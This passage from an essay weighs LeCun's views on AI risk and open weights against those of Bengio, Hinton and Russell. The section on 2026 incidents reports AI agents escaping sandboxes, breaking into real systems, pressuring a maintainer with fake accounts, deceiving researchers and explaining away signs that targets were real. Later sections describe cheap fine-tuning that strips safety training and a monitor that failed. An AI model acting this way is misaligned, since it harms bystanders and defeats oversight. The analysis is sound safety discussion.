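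Bengio, acting as moderator, suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. Bengio was fairly hopeful in 2019, but he was already warning that as systems gain power, their mistakes become more serious and leave less time to react. LeCun agreed that nobody can foresee every consequence of an objective and that designers must be able to change it. But he did not believe anyone would accidentally build a system both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct.

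### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, LeCun and Bengio debated the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat" in Toronto (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it.

Bengio and Tegmark argued that systems smarter than people could arrive sooner than expected, that somebody could give them destructive goals, and that even well-meant goals could lead to a loss of control. LeCun answered that future systems would not be scaled-up chatbots, and that engineers would design them to be controllable. He compared demanding safety methods now to asking for safe jet engines before anyone had invented the jet. Mitchell doubted that a machine could be superintelligent and still misunderstand what people wanted from it. She also thought talk of extinction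 distracted from harms AI was already causing.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion that AI poses an existential threat, and 33% opposed it. LeCun and Mitchell won because the rules reward the side that gains votes. The organisers, Munk Debates (2023), put the shift at 3%, while the technology blog Global Nerdy puts it at 4%. By either figure, more than six in ten people still supported the motion after the debate.

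### Who gains from the warnings

In late October 2023, days before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would shut out competitors. He told Tegmark that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving the lobbyists ammunition, however sincere they were. LeCun feared a different catastrophe, in which a handful of companies controlled AI, and this fear also drives his position on publishing weights. Andrew Ng, who had founded Google's deep learning team, made a similar charge. Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak about the threat, which hardly fits a plot by large companies. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, denied seeking to capture regulators.

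LeCun had a point about incentives, since a large company can afford licences and audits that would put a small one out of business. This matters for deciding which rules to write, but a warning can be true even if the person who gives it profits from it. The same suspicion applies to opponents of regulation. Bengio argues that they often stand to profit from faster development, and Meta, LeCun's employer, wanted light rules.

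His explanation has since changed. In the October 2026 interview with Forlini, he called talk of AI killing everyone "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" and attributed it to the effective altruism movement, in which AI risk is a major concern. Commercial interest is a poor explanation for the warnings if they hurt the companies that issue them.

### Objective-driven AI

LeCun's positive proposal is objective-driven AI. It uses the planner described in the previous section and adds safety costs to the total that the planner minimises:

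total cost = task cost + (weight × guardrail cost), summed over all guardrails

A guardrail is a built-in penalty or constraint on certain predicted outcomes that applies to every task. Developers now make language models safe mostly by further training, which users can sometimes get around with cleverly worded requests. LeCun's system would check its guardrails each time it chose an action, and such requests could not remove them.

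In a hypothetical example, a robot is fetching coffee and a person is standing in its way. The task cost is the delivery time in seconds, and the only guardrail is the predicted chance of hitting the person, with a weight of 1,000.

| Plan | Seconds | Predicted chance of hitting the person | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight on | 10 | 0.9 | 910 |
| Go round the table | 16 | 0.001 | 17 |
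| Wait for the person to move | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The robot goes round the table. Nobody had to teach it manners in that particular kitchen, which is the appeal of the design.

Now suppose the robot could shove a chair into the person and drive through the gap in 12 seconds. The robot itself touches nobody, so the guardrail cost is zero and the total cost is 12, which is lower than for going round. The designer's rule covers collisions with the robot but overlooks furniture that the robot pushes. This is Bengio's loophole in S, and a penalty for moving chairs would close only this particular loophole.

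A perfect guardrail can also fail if the prediction is wrong. If the world model predicts that the person will step aside, it may put the chance of a collision on the direct route at 0.002. The total is then 12, and the robot drives straight at someone who is not going to move. Searching over many plans makes this worse, because the search favours plans with low totals, and some totals are low only because the model's predictions are wrong.

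A café owner in a hurry could also defeat the guardrail without removing it, by cutting its weight from 1,000 to 5. Driving straight on would then have a cost of 14.5, lower than the cost of just over 16 for going round.

LeCun has answers to some of this. Designers can add terms to the objective, test the system in simulation and make it replan every moment, so that it notices a person who hasn't moved. Laws could forbid tampering. According to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the Seoul event, he conceded that such safety checks are not simple but said that engineering can solve the problem. But the robot has to recognise harm to a person in representations that a network has learned, because no sensor measures it directly, so even a hard-wired guardrail depends on a learned part that can fail. FAIR's robot-arm experiments didn't test such guardrails, because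 the planner minimised only the distance to its goal.

Bengio's talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, proposes nearly the opposite. He would first build non-agentic AI, which explains and predicts without pursuing goals in the world, and use it to monitor the agents that other people build.

### The agents that broke out in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic searched its records and eventually found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained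 it.

LeCun told Forlini that these agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to isolate a program.

He is largely right about prevention. In its September assessment of its four cases, Anthropic says that they would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The models also kept to the exercises they had been set, and the company found no sign of goals beyond them. In the British test, though, UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its normal practice, and the model exceeded the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Better containment would have prevented that too, and the institute has since changed its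 practice.

The claim that the agents did exactly as asked is much weaker, though Anthropic initially took a similar position. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) called the first three cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (a model's disposition to act as its developers intend). According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, so they could mistake real systems for part of the exercise.

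Anthropic withdrew that interpretation in September. It now judges the conduct misaligned and names two faults: reckless pursuit of the task, and biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its surroundings are real. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record and edited what it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same outputs one at a time, were much more likely to recognise them as real.

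Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead far less often. That fits LeCun's account better, since clearer instructions would have helped. An internal research model stopped once it identified its target as real, but it carried on in most reruns.

The British results are harder for LeCun to explain. AISI (2026) replayed its incident in simulation and found that telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack. No reasonable reading of a hacking exercise includes attacking a bystander. In the technical report on those experiments, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) add that the model often attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that doing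 so would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

A weakness of these replays is that the people in them really were simulated, so a model that suspected this was correct. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to count such behaviour as evidence of misalignment, because the models' reasons for thinking the people were simulated were often invalid. In the original incident, the model reasoned the same way about real people.

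LeCun is right that isolation would have stopped these incidents and that, in Anthropic's cases, the models were pursuing their assigned tasks. But a machine that pursues its task without regard for anyone else is what Russell described in 2019. Hinton cites the Hugging Face attack for the same reason and, according to Ma, points out that those agents also worked together and deceived the researchers to hide what they had done. Anthropic found no coordination or concealment in its own four cases.

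LeCun can reply that these were language models, and that his design would have checked its guardrails before acting. But a guardrail against harming real people won't stop a system that has concluded the people aren't real. Something like this happened to one of Anthropic's monitoring programs, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning. LeCun's planner might resist such errors better if engineers trained its model of the world separately from its goals, but nobody has tested that on a system of comparable ability.

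### Where the disagreement lies

The oldest point of dispute is whether harmful subgoals arise without anyone designing them. They now have in a limited form. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, which needed a phone number to register an account, tried to find money to pay for one without being told to. This is far from a general drive for survival or power. Training may be the cause. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight released models tested carried it out, but a variant deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks did so in 38% of runs. LeCun could argue that bad training produced the tendency and that engineers can remove it, while Bengio could reply that developers may instill it by accident, since ordinary training tasks can also reward cheating.

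They also disagree about whether guardrails can be made reliable before very capable systems exist. LeCun thinks the question is premature, because engineers can't make a machine safe until they know how it works. In simulated exercises designed to provoke bad behaviour, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%. This drop gives some support to LeCun, who expects safety to improve in this way. But the fix came after the harmful behaviour, 33% is still high, and Anthropic's checks before release had not detected misalignment this severe. The company has not found a single root cause.

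The most important point of disagreement is whether there will be time to correct mistakes. Aircraft became safe because investigators could study each crash and change the next design. That works as long as someone notices each accident and no single accident is beyond recovery. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company did not find it until August. Two of the organisations affected by the earlier three had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

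LeCun answers that progress is gradual and that defenders have the advantage because they have more resources and can share what they learn, 金融界 reports. Bengio thinks the pace could change abruptly, because a model as good as the best AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies at once and might go from human level to far beyond it in months. In an essay of November 2026, Wang predicts that models will automate AI research. Bengio also doubts that good AI would reliably stop bad AI, since an attacker who strikes first may do irreversible damage before any defence is ready. If LeCun is right about the pace, engineers will learn from the incidents of 2026 as they did from the early jetliners, but if Bengio is right, developers may have few such lessons left before they make a mistake they cannot undo.

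## Whether to publish the weights of powerful models

A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, because anyone may have kept a copy. LeCun thinks companies should publish their basic models anyway, and Meta largely did so from mid-2023 to mid-2025. In 2026, after he had left, Meta first withheld the weights of its best model and then published those of a later version.

### What "open" means

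Open research means publishing papers and methods, usually with code, so that another group with enough money and skill can repeat the work. FAIR did this from the start. With open weights, anyone can download the finished model without paying to train it. Open source is a legal standard from software that requires the licence to let anybody use, change and pass on the program for any purpose.

Meta called its Llama models open source, but the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the open source definition, has objected since Llama 2. The definition rules out licences that discriminate against persons or groups (point 5) or against fields of endeavour (point 6). Tech Newsday's *Meta’s Llama 2 license falls short of open source definition* (2023) explains that Llama 2's licence barred developers from using the model to train other language models and required services with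 more than 700 million monthly users to get special permission from Meta. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* argues that Meta confused open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions".

The critics also objected to Llama 3's license. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* adds that Meta shut out users in the European Union, a restriction that applied to the Llama 3 models that could process images. Few small developers would notice the 700-million-user limit, but LeCun likes to compare open models to Linux, and no company can rewrite the terms of Linux for its next version, as Meta did with Llama.

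### LeCun's case

LeCun gave his reasons to the US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on 19 September 2023. According to the committee's hearing record, *Open Hearing* (2024), he expects AI assistants to mediate everything people do in the digital world and to become the store of all human knowledge. "That cannot be proprietary; it's too dangerous," he said. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* also records this fear of control by a few companies.

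His argument gained support in June 2026, when the US government blocked foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5. Kitson (2026) reported in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* that LeCun compared this to banning the printing press. Access returned on 1 July, but a foreign customer with the weights on its own machines would never have lost it. This is a reason for everyone to have access to a good model, but a weaker reason to publish the strongest ones, since an assistant that handles people's news and paperwork doesn't also need to be an expert at hacking.

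LeCun also told the senators that no single company could cover all the world's languages and cultures, so many people would have to contribute, as they do to Wikipedia. The comparison is loose, because people outside Meta could not change Llama for everyone else the way Wikipedia's editors can change an article. They could only make their own versions. That is still valuable to a university in Dakar, for example, which could train the downloaded weights on Wolof text for a tiny fraction of the cost of starting over.

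By June 2026, LeCun was promoting Project Tapestry, a collaboration closer to Wikipedia in which partners around the world would train a shared model on their own cultural material. They would keep the material local and exchange only the model's parameters. *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) describes his keynote on the project at a United Nations event. LeCun thinks such a collaboration could surpass the proprietary systems, but it would first need a great deal of computing power.

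His safety argument also comes from software. LeCun (2023), in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, noted that Linux and Apache run much of the internet, and argued that outsiders who can test a system will find its weaknesses so that others can fix them. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the hearing and was wary of open release, conceded that users had quickly got around ChatGPT's protections and that open models get more testing from friendly hackers. The analogy works better for finding faults than for fixing them. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code and send out an update, but nobody can locate a fault by reading a model's billions of weights, and copies downloaded before a fix keep the fault.

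LeCun testified that not every model "can or should be open sourced". When Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether the law should require openness, LeCun said it should not, as long as nobody regulated openness "out of existence".

### SB 1047

LeCun believes that governments should regulate what people do with AI and leave research and basic technology alone. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, on these grounds. The bill would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had neglected safety measures, but only for models that cost at least $100 million to train, VentureBeat reported. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed it, arguing that it regulated how companies develop models instead of the harm people do with them, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). LeCun warned that "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die," as quoted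 in The Nation (2024).

Few start-ups spend $100 million on training a model, so the bill could have harmed most of them only indirectly. It would have left the original developer with duties for copies that other people had cheaply modified, though it did not forbid publishing weights. Meta's lawyers might then have advised it to stop publishing, and start-ups that built on Llama would have lost the weights they relied on. That outcome is plausible but was never tested, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

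Hinton and Bengio both supported the California bill. Writing in Fortune (2024), Bengio argued that companies would not put safety first while they had such large incentives to put profit first, and that California had to act because Congress was gridlocked. LeCun said many supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, which he blamed on inexperience and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead". VentureBeat presents this as an answer to Hinton, but it is a much better fit for the hundred or so AI company employees who had signed a letter supporting the bill, since Hinton no longer had an employer in the industry.

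Regulating only uses is difficult because somebody has to find the user. A person who runs downloaded weights at home, perhaps in another country, leaves the police very little evidence.

### The case against publication

A company that runs its own model can watch how people use it, cut off a user and change what the model will do. Releasing the weights irreversibly ends that control. As Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, "It's entirely out of your hands" (full exchange in Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Bengio and Russell also testified at the hearing.

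That September, LeCun answered that developers had been publishing language models for three years and "the harm has not materialized so far". He was harsher on X on 22 November 2026, accusing Amodei of hyping the dangers since GPT-2 "so that open models would be made illegal" (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*).

LeCun has a point about GPT-2. OpenAI, where Amodei was then a research executive, held back the full model in February 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Researchers at Cornell later tested how credible the model's text was. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for a version half its size, according to 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026). Holding back the larger model had prevented very little. But that false alarm is poor evidence about the risks of releasing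 models that can break into computer networks.

In July 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on publishing weights. He wants compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. LeCun could fairly reply that such tests may amount to a ban. If testers have to assume that users will remove the safeguards, then beyond a certain level of capability no model with published weights will pass.

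That assumption is realistic. Anyone with the weights can train a chat model a little further on examples of it complying with dangerous requests. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did this to Llama 2 in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023). With one graphics processor and less than $200, they cut its refusal rate for harmful requests to about 1% on two tests. LeCun told the senators that Meta had spent thousands of hours attacking its own model, but that work offered no protection against this kind of retraining.

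LeCun replies that the safeguards matter less than people think, because a criminal can learn little from a model trained on public text that he couldn't find with a search engine. This was a reasonable argument about Llama 2, but it is now much weaker for hacking, where a model can do the work, not just describe it.

Hinton and Bengio are most concerned about where publishing weights will lead. Hinton has compared weights to the fissile material for a bomb, because they are the expensive part and the rest is cheap once somebody has them. Bengio accepts that openness has served science well, but he expects its risks to outweigh its benefits as models become more capable, and he doesn't think a company should decide alone when that has happened. LeCun answers, as he does in the dispute over extinction, that progress is gradual and defenders have the advantage. He agrees that some models should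 stay closed, so in practice they disagree about which ones and who should decide.

### What Meta did

Meta withdrew its Galactica demo in November 2022, but researchers could still get the weights. LeCun sarcastically asked the critics whether they were happy now that they could no longer have fun misusing the demo.

FAIR gave the first Llama only to researchers it had vetted. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan, where people could get them without being vetted. LeCun described the vetting to the senators as a way to test what people might use the system for, but he did not mention the leak in that answer.

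| Release | Date | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | February 2023 | Vetted researchers only, no commercial use |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Free download and commercial use, with the limits described above |
| Llama 3 and 3.1 | April and July 2024 | Similar; from 3.1, developers could use its output to train other models |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Similar |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Open weights, Apache 2.0 licence |
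| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Open weights, Meta's own licence |

Mark Zuckerberg argued for openness in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Much of his argument was about business. Meta did not want to depend on a rival's platform, as it had depended on Apple's, and it lost little by giving models away because selling access to them was not its business. A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

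Meta kept the first Muse Spark closed, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described as a change of strategy, though Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow (Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026)). The first of these was Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that runs on a home computer (Davison, *Meta launches open AI model* (2026)). Meta released Glimmer under the Apache licence, which the Open Source Initiative approves, after declining to use an approved licence for Llama.

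Muse Spark Open is far larger, with 816 billion parameters, and is a version of Muse Spark 1.2, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta attached "limited commercial terms" to it. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model received extra safety training and met the company's thresholds for release. Meta also recommends a tool for training the model further and explains how to run it on two desktop computers, where nobody else can see what it does. Users can undo the extra safety training, so the important result is how the model behaves after somebody has tried to undo it.

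LeCun's part in these decisions is poorly documented. He told the Senate that he advised Meta on AI strategy but that his work did "not involve developing products or policies". He says he had almost nothing to do with the language models after the first Llama, and he had left Meta before Muse. He was the best-known advocate of the open releases, so much so that the Open Source Initiative asked its supporters to press him and Zuckerberg to change the licence. But Zuckerberg had the power to decide, and the reasons he gave in his essay would have appealed to him without LeCun's influence.

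### The evidence of 2026

China has overtaken the United States in open-weight models. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, led Artificial Analysis's ranking of them on 3 December 2026. Meta claims only to have the best American one. In 2023 LeCun had told the senators that openness would keep the United States ahead, while Warner warned that published models would also help foreign governments. By 2025 LeCun had adjusted his argument. According to 观察者网, he said the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek showed open source catching up with closed models, rather than China catching up with America.

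Open models such as Kimi only partly achieve the spread of power that LeCun wanted. A hospital in Nairobi can run Kimi without permission from anyone in California or Beijing, and can retrain it to change its answers. But only a few organisations can afford to make such a model, and they decide whether to publish the weights. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November without releasing its weights.

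Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Attackers had paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). LeCun can therefore no longer say that the harm has not materialised. It is unclear how much of it depends on open weights, since criminals who can't download a model can evidently buy illicit access to one. The agency also found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

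Moonshot has tried a precaution that is harder to undo than refusals. It removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so about five-sixths of the improvement remained. Presumably most of that comes from programming skill, which no developer wants to remove. The weights became public only on 4 November, so this model can't have started the rise in attacks, but it is much more capable than the open models available when LeCun testified.

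Better evidence would come from giving two groups of testers the same targets. One group would use an open model stripped of its safeguards, and the other would use everything a criminal could get without that model, including resold access to closed models. Finding that the first group did little better, even with the newest models, would greatly strengthen LeCun's position, while an advantage that grew with each release would do the same for Bengio's. Investigators could also record which model was used in each real attack. On concentration, it would help to know how many countries and small companies run their services on open models, and whether a project like Tapestry can train a competitive one.

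LeCun will soon face this question at his own company, AMI Labs. It has promised open publications and open-source code, but that doesn't commit it to releasing the weights of its best models. He told the Senate that openness should cover the basic technology and "not the products that are built on top of it", which leaves the company free to keep its products closed. A trained world model could reasonably count as either basic technology or a product.
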